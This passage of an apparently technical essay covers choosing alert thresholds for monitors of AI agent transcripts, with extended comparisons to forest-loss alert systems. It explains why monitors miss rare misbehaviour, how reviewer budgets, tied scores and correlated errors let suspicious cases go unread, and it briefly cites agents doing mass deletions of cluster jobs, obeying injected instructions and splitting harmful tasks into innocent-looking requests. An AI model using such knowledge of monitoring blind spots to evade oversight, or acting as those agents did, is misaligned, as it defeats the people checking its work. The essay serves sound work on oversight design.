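With equal numbers of good and bad transcripts, those rates give a precision of 97%. Precision falls to 25% when 1% of transcripts are bad, and to 0.3% when 100 in a million are bad, which means about 300 false flags for each true one. The fine-tuned model's perfect recall also applied only to the type of misbehaviour it was trained on, and it missed 86% of specification gaming in code.

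The published results can be converted to a more realistic base rate with Bayes' rule, because miss rates and false-alarm rates do not depend on the proportion of bad cases. But the benchmark is too small to measure the very low false-alarm rates needed when misbehaviour is rare. A monitor that raised no false alarms on all 1,505 harmless cases could still, at 95% confidence, have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.2%, or about 2,000 false alarms in a million transcripts. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

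Those harmless cases would also have to resemble ordinary work. Abbasi and colleagues show how much this matters with a simple detector that ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time. Its precision was 7.6% at a 2% attack rate, or about 12 false alerts for each true one, and 0.4% at a 0.1% attack rate. With the attack rate held at 2%, precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were routine and 3.9% when all were "hard negatives" that are easy to mistake for attacks. A developer whose staff do a lot of security research might see precision closer to the lower figure.

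Forest scientists see the same distortion when they deliberately oversample cleared land. Doblas Prieto and colleagues found that the Japanese radar system JJ-FAST had 94% precision when they counted each sample point equally, but 31% when they weighted the points by the area they represented.

Benchmarks are more useful for choosing between monitors. Precision rises with r/f at every base rate, so the monitor with the higher ratio always has the higher precision. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, argues that about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false at a 2% base rate, but that the ranking of the tools would be the same at any base rate. This is correct only if recall and false-positive rates stay the same outside the benchmark, and they may not. Abbasi and colleagues found that the ranking of their detectors changed once about half of the agents'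 tool calls involved tools the detectors had not seen in training. A detector with near-perfect results on one benchmark did no better than chance on another.

Another remedy is to report precision at an assumed real-world base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, uses 8%, a rate of malicious user queries, as a stand-in for the unknown rate of model misbehaviour. No model met the benchmark's "lenient" standard of a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%. At an 8% base rate, a monitor that caught 75% of cases would have needed a false-positive rate of at most 2.8% to reach that precision. If sabotage is much rarer than 8%, the false-positive rate would have to be far lower.

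### What a flag rate reveals

On real traffic nobody knows the base rate in advance, but a developer can easily count flags. The flag rate q combines true and false flags:

q = πr + (1 − π)f

A measured flag rate is not enough to determine the three unknown numbers behind it. Each row below would produce a flag rate of 1%, which Anthropic reported for one of its monitors. The counts are per million transcripts.

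| Base rate | Recall | False-positive rate | True flags | Missed cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.99% | 90 | 10 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.10% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.53% | 5,000 | 45,000 | 50% |

The flag rate puts a ceiling on the false-positive rate, since there cannot be more false flags than flags. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the two rates are almost equal, and Pramod and colleagues note that a limit on flags then amounts to a limit on false positives. OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of sessions thus imply a false-positive rate of at most about 0.01% at that severity. We cannot tell from these alerts how much misbehaviour the monitor missed, because a monitor that never flagged anything would have an even lower flag rate.

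Reviewers can estimate precision by reading a random sample of the flagged transcripts. Precision multiplied by the flag rate gives πr, the share of all transcripts that are both bad and flagged, and the base rate must be at least that high. To estimate how much higher it is, reviewers need to sample the unflagged transcripts separately.

The flag rate can be a badly misleading estimate of the rate of misbehaviour. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives the relative error for rare events as approximately f/π − (1 − r + f), where f is the false-positive rate, π the true rate and r the recall. With a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 90% recall, the measured rate would be 0.19%, or 90% too high, and about half of the apparent cases would be false. False alarms can inflate the estimate many times over, while missed cases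 can at most reduce it to zero. In the first row of the table, the flag rate is 100 times the base rate. However, when experts checked the false positives in that work, they typically found borderline material, so a higher measured rate could still reflect a real decline in quality.

A change in the flag rate is also hard to interpret. In the million-transcript example with a 1% false-positive rate, doubling the number of bad transcripts from 100 to 200 would raise the number of flags from 10,089 to 10,178, an increase of less than 1%. A modest shift in the kind of work that staff give their agents could easily hide that increase. With a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the same doubling would raise the number of flags from 100 to 190.

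## From monitor score to threshold

A monitor usually produces a number, such as a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and someone has to decide how high that number must be to flag a transcript. The right threshold depends on what the scores mean, how much harm each kind of error does, and how many transcripts people can read.

### Ranking and calibration

A monitor ranks well if it tends to score harmful transcripts higher than harmless ones. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a random harmful transcript scores above a random harmless one. A monitor is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 20% of the transcripts it scores 0.2 are harmful.

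A monitor can rank transcripts well without being well calibrated, or the reverse. If it gave every harmful transcript 0.9 and every harmless one 0.8, it would rank them perfectly, but its scores would be badly wrong as probabilities. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that gave every transcript 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which ones to review.

Many models are better at ranking cases than at estimating their probabilities. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats related clues as independent, pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. A language model's score of 8 out of 10 is even less likely to mean an 80% probability, since only the prompt defines the scale.

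Summary measures of calibration can hide errors in the scores that matter most. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) reports a common one, the expected calibration error, using ten bins of scores. It is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of positives in each bin, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. The top bin may contain the only transcripts that anyone reviews, but if it holds just 0.02% of all transcripts, it can add at most 0.0002 to the average, however wrong its scores are.

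### Turning scores into probabilities

To calibrate a monitor, researchers collect transcripts with known verdicts and fit a curve from score to probability. Logistic fitting, also called Platt scaling, uses an S-shaped curve. *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) gives it as

P(bad | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B))

Here f is the raw score, and A and B are the values that make the known verdicts most probable. A is negative when a higher score means more suspicion. Fitting A and B requires cases from outside the monitor's training data, or the curve will be overconfident.

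Isotonic fitting assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error from the verdicts. Suppose five transcripts, from lowest to highest score, are harmless, bad, harmless, bad and bad. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method averages their verdicts, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method's weakness is that it can assign certainty on little evidence, as it does here for the top scores with only two cases.

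Both methods are difficult when misbehaviour is rare. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, researchers who labelled 10,000 random transcripts would find only one bad transcript on average. Even if they found ten transcripts with the same score and two were bad, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of bad transcripts at that score would run from about 3% to 56%.

The usual advice for small samples is to fit a logistic curve (Platt scaling), which has only two numbers to estimate. The 2017 work on loan defaults and *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks* (2018) both warn that isotonic fitting can overfit when data are scarce. But *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) found that isotonic fitting did better for classifiers of rare categories, with only tens of labelled examples. The earlier comparison it cites in favour of Platt scaling used fairly balanced categories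 and thousands of labels. A curve of the wrong shape can evidently do more harm than a noisy step function, so a developer with few positives should try both methods on cases held back from the fitting.

Researchers often deal with the shortage by keeping every known bad case and only a small share of the harmless ones. This inflates the scores of any model trained on the result. If they keep a share k of the harmless cases, the model's odds are 1/k times too high, so keeping 1% makes them 100 times too high. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that Platt scaling cannot properly correct such scores even when the underlying model is perfect, although it usually improves them because they are so inflated.

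Multiplying the odds by k adds log k to the log-odds. A logistic curve applied to the probability itself has the wrong shape to reproduce this shift, but one applied to the log-odds can reproduce it exactly, with A = −1 and B = −log k. Practitioners usually apply Platt scaling to log-odds anyway, according to *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies*.

### Correcting for the base rate

The same arithmetic converts a score calibrated on a test set into a probability for real traffic. If a share t of the test cases is bad, and a share π of real transcripts,

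odds in use = odds on the test set × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [t / (1 − t)]

On a test set that is half positive, the last factor is 1, so a calibrated score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If one real transcript in 10,000 is bad, the factor is 1/9,999, and the same score means odds of about 0.0099, or a probability of about 1%.

| Calibrated score on a half-positive test set | Probability if 1 in 1,000 is bad | Probability if 1 in 10,000 is bad |
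|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 91% | 50% |

When bad transcripts are rare, nearly all the useful differences in score lie between 0.99 and 1. Few test sets can support such fine distinctions. A score of 0.9999 implies that such a score is 9,999 times as common among bad transcripts as among harmless ones, and a thousand harmless examples are too few to check that.

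The correction is exact only if the share of harmful transcripts is all that changes between testing and use. Stucchio calls this situation label shift and works through it on his blog. Harmful and harmless transcripts must each score as they did in testing. If staff do more security research than the test cases included, harmless transcripts will score higher in use and the corrected probabilities will be too high.

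The developer also has to supply π, which is usually a guess. In the example, a base rate ten times higher or lower would change the 1% to 9% or 0.1%. This uncertainty carries over to any threshold rule that depends on probabilities.

### Weighing the cost of errors

Let C_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless transcript and C_FN the cost of missing a bad one. For a transcript with probability p of being bad, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP and leaving it alone has an expected cost of pC_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

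p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) proves how to change the share of negatives in a training set so that an ordinary classifier makes the least harmful decisions when some errors are worse than others. Elkan then argues that this rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that some common methods produce. For those methods, moving the threshold is a more dependable way to account for how much harm each kind of error does.

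In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) applied a penalty-based decision rule to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, a language model scored the rest, and a guard then either allowed each action or passed it to a person. The penalty was 50 for allowing an action in the "blocked" category, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for interrupting a safe one. The policy with the lowest penalty passed almost everything to a person. With a stronger model, the guard could safely allow only a small fraction of the actions.

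That result depends heavily on the test set. Turan chose hard cases, and the guard should have stopped two thirds of the actions. In traffic where one transcript in 10,000 is bad, the same 50-to-1 ratio would put the threshold at about 0.995 on the half-positive scale, so a good monitor would flag very little.

If missing a case is treated as far worse than a false alarm, the monitor again flags nearly everything. If a miss were a million times as bad, the threshold would be a probability of one in a million, far below the average transcript's one in 10,000. The monitor would flag every transcript except those that looked about a hundred times safer than average. The formula doesn't account for whether there are enough reviewers to read them.

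The cost rule therefore suits decisions where extra flags are acceptable, such as whether to send a transcript to a second, more expensive model. The rule also needs reliable probabilities. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) studies how the threshold, the spread of scores and the review budget together determine performance, and advises checking calibration before choosing a threshold.

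Even then, the calculated threshold may not give the lowest cost in practice. Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, give an example from bank lending in which accepting a bad borrower costs 3 and rejecting a good one costs 1. In theory, the bank should lend when the chance of a good borrower exceeds 3/4. For one widely used type of model, the threshold with the lowest measured cost differed substantially from 3/4. The slides recommend trying many thresholds on held-out data and, if two do equally well, choosing the one in the wider low-cost range. With only a handful of known positives, though, the measured cost would be mostly noise.

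### Limiting false alarms

A developer can avoid estimating costs and base rates by setting a maximum false-positive rate, α. The threshold is then the lowest score θ for which

share of harmless transcripts scoring θ or more ≤ α

This method requires no examples of misbehaviour. Pramod and colleagues use it to set thresholds in their misuse-monitoring benchmark, which contains about 6,200 artificial transcripts. Some show an agent obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Others show a "decomposition attack", in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. For their main results, they allow a false-positive rate of 10%.

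Thresholds set from a small sample met that limit only imprecisely. When the researchers fixed thresholds on 58 harmless transcripts and applied them to 525 others in the decomposition test, the actual false-positive rates ranged from 1.3% to 13.0%. The monitor at 1.3% caught 54% of the attacks, but it could have caught 86% with a threshold that used the full 10% allowed.

The limit also holds only for harmless traffic like the sample. The same researchers made transcripts in which an agent was working through a decomposition attack but refused to take the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these on most models, at thresholds that flagged no more than 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts. A reviewer might want to see some of those cases, but reviewing them would take more time than the 10% figure implies.

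A false-alarm limit best suits a blocking monitor, because the main harm from its errors is interrupted work, which grows with the number of harmless sessions it stops. The threshold also affects when such a monitor stops the agent. Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carried out the attack. Their best monitor on this measure flagged 93% of decomposition attacks, but only about half of the attacks were first flagged in that window. Most of the rest were flagged earlier. The researchers examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email. An early flag does no harm if a person reads the whole transcript later, but a blocking monitor would have stopped the agent before it had clearly done anything wrong. A stricter threshold sometimes improves the timing but misses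 more attacks.

### Fixing the number of reviews

If a team can read K of every N transcripts, the simplest rule is to read the K with the highest scores. Only the ranking matters, so the team does not need calibrated scores or the base rate.

Suppose the team can read 200 of every million transcripts, or 0.02%. Because nearly all transcripts are harmless, the highest false-positive rate the team can handle is also about 0.02%, or somewhat less if many of the 200 are real cases.

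To set the threshold in advance, the team scores 50,000 harmless transcripts and picks the threshold that 0.02% of them, or ten transcripts, exceed. The tenth-highest score depends largely on chance, so the true share of harmless transcripts above the threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.034%. The team might plan for 200 flags per million transcripts and receive 100 or 340. With a sample of a million, about 200 transcripts would exceed the threshold, and the plausible range would narrow to roughly 170 to 230 flags per million.

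The team could set a stricter threshold, at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. It would then be at least 95% sure of receiving no more than 200 flags per million, but the expected number would fall to about 100. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions* compares policies with and without this kind of protection, including one that uses the best threshold that met the target on the calibration data and another that adds a statistical margin so that the threshold has at most a 10% chance of failing the target. With more calibration data, adding the margin reduces the expected number of flags by less.

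A large developer cannot use a single threshold to narrow all its traffic to what people have time to review. Apollo Research estimates that people at Anthropic read at most about one transcript in a million, which implies a review budget of 0.0001%. A developer would need to score ten million harmless transcripts to find ten above a threshold that strict, and the monitor would have to distinguish reliably among the few most suspicious transcripts. Anthropic's first stage instead flags around 1% of the traffic it reads, and later stages narrow that down further.

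A limit on reviews is connected to the cost rule. When reviewing time is scarce, reading one transcript means not reading another, so each review has an extra price, s, on top of its ordinary cost. The rule becomes

p > (C_FP + s) / (C_FP + C_FN)

When reviewers have spare capacity, s is zero and the original threshold applies. Otherwise, s rises until the number of flags matches the number of reviews available. Suppose again that C_FP is 1 and C_FN is 50, so the original threshold is 2%, but the team's last available review goes to a transcript with a 10% chance of being bad. Then s = 0.1 × 51 − 1 = 4.1. One more review would save about 4.1 times the cost of a false alarm, which can help a manager judge whether to hire another reviewer.

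The benefit of extra reviews can be uneven. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for agents that spend money, a detector caught 26% of cases with a review budget of 1% and 44% with a budget of 5%. It caught no more with a budget of 10%, but 69% with a budget of 20%. Plotting the share of cases caught against the number of reviews would show such flat stretches before a team sets its review budget.

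### When harmless transcripts share the top score

All these rules assume that a suitable threshold exists, which may not be true if many harmless transcripts share the top score. Pramod and colleagues call the resulting minimum false-positive rate a saturation floor.

A monitor can rank transcripts well and still have no usable threshold. One monitor in their benchmark had an AUC of 0.91 on decomposition attacks but gave the top score to 15% of harmless transcripts, so it had no usable threshold at the 10% limit. When the researchers tightened the limit to 2%, a level common in research on controlling untrusted AI systems, five of the six main test set-ups with Google's open model Gemma 4 also had no usable threshold.

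*Agentic Commerce Bench* had the same problem when its detector had to block no more than 1% of legitimate sessions. So many of these sessions shared the highest score that the only threshold within the limit would have blocked nothing. The benchmark therefore let the detector exceed the limit, and reported block rates of 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5%.

A team can still stay within its review budget by choosing at random among the tied transcripts, but it loses most of the monitor's value. If 1% of harmless transcripts share the top score and the team can review 0.02%, it can read about one in 50 of the tied transcripts. It would then catch at most about 2% of the bad transcripts, even if all of them had the top score.

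Finer scores are a better remedy. Pramod and colleagues asked most models for five scores and averaged them, which gave steps of 0.2 instead of 1. They took only one whole-number score from Claude Haiku 4.5, which they tested on a quarter of the benchmark. For that model, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts in the decomposition test, and a threshold of 10 flagged none. They had no threshold in between, so they had to use 10, which caught 55% of the attacks.

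The probability that a model assigns to the word "unsafe" when it gives its verdict can also provide finer scores. In the decomposition test, specialised safety classifiers scored this way put few harmless transcripts at the top of the scale. Isotonic fitting makes scores coarser, because it gives the same value to all scores on the same flat step of the staircase.

Counting the distinct scores a monitor produces is an easy way to find such problems. One model in the benchmark used up its output allowance on reasoning before giving a score, so the software recorded the minimum score. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. With the reasoning mode switched off, the AUC was 0.97 and the number of distinct scores rose from 10 to 303.

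### Why the queue needs slack

A threshold that produces, on average, exactly as many flags as reviewers can handle is too low, because flags do not arrive evenly. The backlog from a busy day carries over, but reviewers cannot use a quiet day to read flags that have not yet arrived.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, flags that arrive at random and reviews that vary in length. If the reviewer can handle m cases a day and a cases arrive, the mean time from arrival to completion is

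1 / (m − a) days

For a reviewer who can handle 50 cases a day:

| Arrivals per day | Share of capacity in use | Mean time to completion | Mean number of unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 0.04 day | 1 |
| 40 | 80% | 0.1 day | 4 |
| 45 | 90% | 0.2 day | 9 |
| 49 | 98% | 1 day | 49 |

Going from 40 to 49 arrivals increases the work by less than a quarter but makes the delay ten times as long. At 50, the average backlog grows without limit.

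Real queues may do worse than this. One confusing project can set off dozens of flags in an afternoon, and reviewers may make more mistakes under load, which the model doesn't include. A threshold estimated from ten transcripts, as in the earlier example, could also overload a team that had planned for 80% use.

The faster a team must respond, the more spare capacity it needs. OpenAI says it sends higher-severity cases to a reviewer within 30 minutes. In the simple model, a round-the-clock service that could handle 50 cases a day could receive only 25 a day to keep the average wait before review to about half an hour. On average, half its capacity would be idle, and some cases would still wait much longer.

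A team that reads the top 50 cases each week and discards the rest has no backlog, so it can use its full capacity. But the effective threshold changes from week to week. A case that would be read in a quiet week might go unread in a busy one, and an agent that started many suspicious-looking but harmless tasks could push a serious case out of the top 50. This arrangement works better for finding patterns across many sessions than for catching a single urgent incident.

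### How forest systems chose

Forest-alert designers have mostly chosen to limit false alarms. Weisse and Pickens acknowledge this about GLAD, and advise against using its alerts to calculate the total area of forest loss, partly because the system misses so much of it.

RADD combined a probability threshold with a minimum size. The original version, described in *Forest disturbance alerts for the Congo Basin using Sentinel-1* (Reiche, Mullissa and colleagues, 2021), joined neighbouring alert pixels into patches and deleted any smaller than 0.2 hectares, or 20 pixels. Random noise in the radar signal and local changes in moisture can easily affect a few pixels, but seldom affect 20 adjacent ones in the same way. The minimum size therefore removes many false alarms that a higher probability threshold might let through.

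In 2019, RADD reported about three times as much disturbed forest as GLAD in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and about 40 times as much in Equatorial Guinea. GLAD's conservative alerting cannot explain all of that difference, because the ratio was highest in the Congo Basin's cloudiest countries, where clouds often block the view of GLAD's optical satellites.

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) went further with a radar system it built for field teams. According to Doblas Prieto and colleagues, INPE designed it to minimize false alarms and to produce small files instead of large images. The system reported only clearings of at least one hectare. Japan's JJ-FAST had a higher minimum of two hectares, partly because its images were coarser.

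### What caution does to small clearings

One objection to such rules is that they hide small events. Weisse and Pickens defend GLAD by arguing that a few detected pixels in a patch are enough, but this depends on the size of the patch. Suppose a cautious system detects 30% of cleared pixels and its misses are independent. It would detect at least one pixel in 97% of ten-pixel clearings, but in only 51% of two-pixel clearings, which cover about 0.2 hectares in GLAD's images. A minimum-size rule is stricter because it removes every clearing below the limit, however clear the evidence.

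Small disturbances are also common. Nearly 80% of the disturbances that RADD mapped in the Congo Basin were smaller than half a hectare, and they made up a third of the disturbed area. Reiche and colleagues think many came from selective logging. They estimated that RADD caught 95% of disturbances of at least 0.2 hectares, but 83.5% when they included smaller ones. Both estimates have standard errors of more than 25 percentage points, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, though the rule implies that the detection rate is lower when smaller disturbances are included.

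Doblas Prieto and colleagues tested this more directly by running INPE's system over the same parts of the Amazon with both its strict settings and looser ones modelled on other radar systems.

| | Strict settings | Looser settings |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest clearing reported | 1 hectare | 0.1 hectares |
| Area reported as cleared | 118 km² | 314 km² |
| Precision | 100% | 98.3% |
| Recall | 49.7% | 90.3% |
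| Recall in patches under 0.25 hectares | 3.5% | 59.8% |

The precision and recall figures count each sampled point equally. When the researchers weighted points by the area they represented, overall recall was 42% with the strict settings and 78% with the looser ones.

The objection is therefore correct for this system, because the strict settings hid almost all the small clearings and half of the sampled clearing, while adding very little precision. None of the 220 detections sampled under the strict settings was a false alarm, but that result is compatible with a false share of up to 1.4%. The measured share under the looser settings was 1.7%.

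The researchers changed several settings at once in this test, so the minimum size limit may not account for the whole difference. They also drew the small patches from the maps of three systems, including INPE's looser version. The sample therefore excluded small clearings that all three had missed, so 59.8% is probably too high.

The optical system GLAD-S2 is a useful comparison because the researchers did not use its map to choose the small patches. It also had no false alarms in the test, but it reported clearings down to 0.1 hectares and caught 57% of the small patches, so its precision did not depend on leaving out everything under a hectare. RADD's developers hoped to lower its minimum clearing size without adding many false alarms. The version in this comparison used a minimum of 0.1 hectares, caught 70% of the small patches, and had an overall precision of 98.3%.

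INPE's strict settings make more sense as a way to limit work. The looser settings reported 2.7 times as much cleared land, and a field team that can visit only a few sites might reasonably prefer the largest. But leaving small clearings out of the data hides them from people who could use that information, such as a community watching for a new logging road. A team could instead keep the small clearings in the data and list the large ones first.

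Filters on transcripts can work like a minimum size. A rule that requires several suspicious steps will miss a single destructive command, and a filter that prioritises the most serious harms will remove lesser ones. Anthropic thinks its second stage probably dropped the two mass deletions of cluster jobs because the filter emphasised routes to high-risk outcomes, which they did not fit. Anthropic says it would have wanted to see the deletions.

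## Confirming an alert with further evidence

A system can partly avoid the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms by opening a case at a low threshold, then confirming it at a higher threshold when more evidence arrives. RADD, the radar-based forest alert, works this way.

### RADD's rule, step by step

For each 10-metre pixel, Reiche and colleagues recorded how the radar signal varied in 2017 and 2018, assuming that the forest was intact. RADD uses that record to turn each new image into a probability that the pixel is no longer forest. It then follows four steps:

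1. One image with a non-forest probability above 0.75 triggers an alert.
2. Each later image raises or lowers the probability that the pixel has lost its trees.
3. When that probability passes 0.85, RADD publishes the alert as unconfirmed.
4. If it passes 0.975 within 90 days of the first detection, RADD confirms the alert. Otherwise the alert lapses.

The second step comes from an earlier method, which *A Bayesian Approach to Combine Landsat and ALOS PALSAR Time Series* (2015) tested on a pine plantation in Fiji. If p is the probability so far and s is the non-forest probability from the new image, Bayes' rule gives

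new probability = ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − s))

Each image therefore multiplies the odds by s/(1 − s). A reading of 0.8 multiplies them by four. Starting from even odds, three such readings in a row are enough to confirm an alert:

| Image | Reading | Odds of clearing | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | Triggered but not published |
| Second | 0.8 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | Published as unconfirmed |
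| Third | 0.8 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 | Confirmed |

If the third image had given a reading of 0.2 instead, the probability would have fallen back to 0.80. The 2015 method abandons an alert when its probability drops below 0.5. It also limits every reading to between 0.1 and 0.9, so that no single image can decide the outcome. If the probability again starts at even odds, a first reading of 0.9 is enough to publish an alert but not to confirm it. A second reading of 0.9 would raise the probability to 0.988.

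### How many alerts RADD confirms, and how fast

In four randomly chosen parts of the Congo Basin, RADD eventually confirmed 62% of its unconfirmed alerts. The standard error is 28 percentage points, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

An alert can lapse even when it is correct. At one logging site in the Central African Republic, the forest canopy closed again within one to two months. A gap this brief can close before RADD has enough images to confirm it.

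RADD made most of its confirmations quickly. In the interior of clearings, 74% of confirmed pixels were confirmed within 24 days and 95% within 48. At the edges, where some trees often remained, 53% were confirmed within 24 days and 83% within 48.

RADD confirmed alerts only slightly faster where satellite images were more frequent. It confirmed 62% of pixels within 24 days where the satellite passed every 12 days, and 66% where it passed at least every six days. If every image had added independent evidence, confirmation should have been much faster with the more frequent passes. Wet ground can distort several images in a row, which may explain the small difference, although the two groups of pixels also cover different places.

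Checking an alert against more images cannot correct a mistake that affects all of them. When Reiche and colleagues checked a sample of alerts, seven of the 12 false alarms came from swamp or savannah that their base map had wrongly marked as forest. Another radar image of the same swamp would probably lead to the same error.

### When two forest systems agree

Global Forest Watch combines GLAD, GLAD-S2, RADD and DIST-ALERT in one map layer. Berger and colleagues explain that an alert from any of these systems appears on the map, usually at low confidence. Its confidence rises to "high" when the same system gathers more evidence, and to "highest" when a second system reports the same pixel within 180 days.

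The combined layer is faster because users see whichever alert comes first. In the Amazon basin in 2021, when the layer had three systems, it alerted users to forest loss nine days earlier on average than any one system alone. When two systems agree, users can also be more confident in an alert without waiting weeks or months for one system to confirm its own.

Berger and colleagues say that the highest level effectively eliminates false positives, because two systems with different data and algorithms rarely make the same error. Global Forest Watch's *Higher Resolution Alerts Offer More Detailed Picture of Forest Loss* overstates the case by calling the systems "completely independent from each other". RADD and GLAD-S2 have used the same forest map, so both could raise an alert over land that was never forest. DIST-ALERT, which joined the layer in January 2026, uses images from the same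 satellites as GLAD and GLAD-S2, so it may agree with one of them because both misclassified the same hazy image. Agreement between a radar system and an optical one is better evidence than agreement between two optical systems, but the layer gives both the same label.

### Radar and optical alerts in the Amazon

Doblas Prieto and colleagues compared four radar systems with the optical system GLAD-S2 in four areas of the Amazon basin throughout 2020. The radar systems were RADD, JJ-FAST, one from the French laboratory CESBIO, and one from INPE, which was tested at its strict and looser settings. A team member who had not helped develop any of the systems judged about 1,500 points from monthly satellite images, plus 150 more in small clearings.

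The researchers also simulated three combined systems by adding GLAD-S2's alerts to those of a radar system. The figures below count each point equally.

| System | Precision | Recall | Recall in clearings under 0.25 hectares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLAD-S2 (optical) | 100% | 84.9% | 57.5% |
| RADD | 98.3% | 92.1% | 70.1% |
| CESBIO | 99.0% | 89.4% | 58.6% |
| INPE, looser settings | 98.3% | 90.3% | 59.8% |
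| INPE, strict settings | 100% | 49.7% | 3.5% |
| JJ-FAST | 94.4% | 23.0% | 4.6% |
| GLAD-S2 or RADD | 98.4% | 96.6% | 86.2% |
| GLAD-S2 or CESBIO | 99.1% | 95.5% | 78.2% |
| GLAD-S2 or INPE, looser settings | 98.4% | 96.2% | 81.6% |

The test somewhat favours radar. The sample came from three radar systems' maps, so clearings that only GLAD-S2 had found were less likely to be in it.

Combining radar with optical images helped, especially for small clearings. The two kinds of sensor fail for different reasons. Radar can miss felled trees until someone burns or removes them, while the optical system, GLAD-S2, can misclassify the bright ground of an open-pit mine as cloud. Which system confirmed alerts first varied by region. Confirmed alerts from RADD, the radar system, came 41 days before GLAD-S2's on the cloudy border of French Guiana and Suriname, but 32 days after them in Calha Norte in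 northern Brazil.

In the same counts, requiring both GLAD-S2 and RADD to detect a clearing would have caught 356 of the 443 cleared points, or 80%, with no false alarms. GLAD-S2 on its own detected 85%, also with no false alarms, so adding the RADD requirement would have missed more real clearings without improving the measured precision.

### What counts as further evidence about a transcript

Later satellite images can help confirm a forest-loss alert, but a finished transcript doesn't change. To check an alert about a transcript, a developer can have a stronger model read it, give the monitor more context (such as the user's earlier instructions), or look for evidence elsewhere (such as the state of the server the agent was using). Checking every transcript this way would be expensive, so a cheaper first check usually selects which ones to examine further. Anthropic's search for break-ins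 used this approach, and Claude had to review only about 2% of the transcripts.

Running the same monitor again adds much less evidence. If a monitor scores a transcript 0.8 three times, RADD's formula would raise the probability to 0.985, but all three scores come from one model reading the same text. A mistake in interpreting the task will probably affect all of them. Averaging the scores can reduce random variation, but multiplying them together would wrongly treat them as independent evidence.

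### Requiring both monitors or either one

Suppose two monitors each have 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. If an alert requires both monitors to flag a transcript, recall is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and the false-positive rate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%. If one flag is enough, the pair misses only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of bad transcripts, so recall is 99%, but the false-positive rate is about 2%.

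For a million transcripts, of which 100 are bad:

| Rule | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both must flag | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Either may flag | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

Requiring both monitors to flag a transcript also takes less computation than letting either one flag it, because the second monitor reads only the 1% of transcripts that the first has flagged, instead of all of them. The second monitor can therefore be slow and expensive to run.

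A developer can combine the rules by letting either of two monitors flag a transcript and then requiring a third to agree. If the third has the same error rates and its errors are also unrelated to the others', the team would receive 89 true flags and about 199 false ones. That is eight more real cases than under the "both" rule, and about 100 more false alarms.

### What correlated errors do

These figures depend heavily on the monitors' errors being unrelated. Two monitors that both mistake security research for an attack will raise many of the same false alarms. Varying how often the second monitor repeats the first one's errors, while keeping each monitor's error rates fixed, shows the effect of this overlap.

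| Chance of repeating a false alarm | Chance of repeating a miss | Both must flag: recall | Both must flag: false-positive rate | Both must flag: precision | Either may flag: recall | Either may flag: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated) | 10% (unrelated) | 81% | 0.01% | 45% | 99% | 1.99% |
| 10% | 20% | 82% | 0.1% | 7.6% | 98% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 95% | 1.5% |
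| 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 90% | 1% |

A modest overlap in false alarms removes most of the benefit of requiring both monitors to agree. If the second monitor repeats one in ten of the first monitor's false alarms, precision falls from 45% to 7.6%. The "either" rule is less affected in absolute terms, but in the third row the pair still misses five times as many cases as it would if the errors were unrelated.

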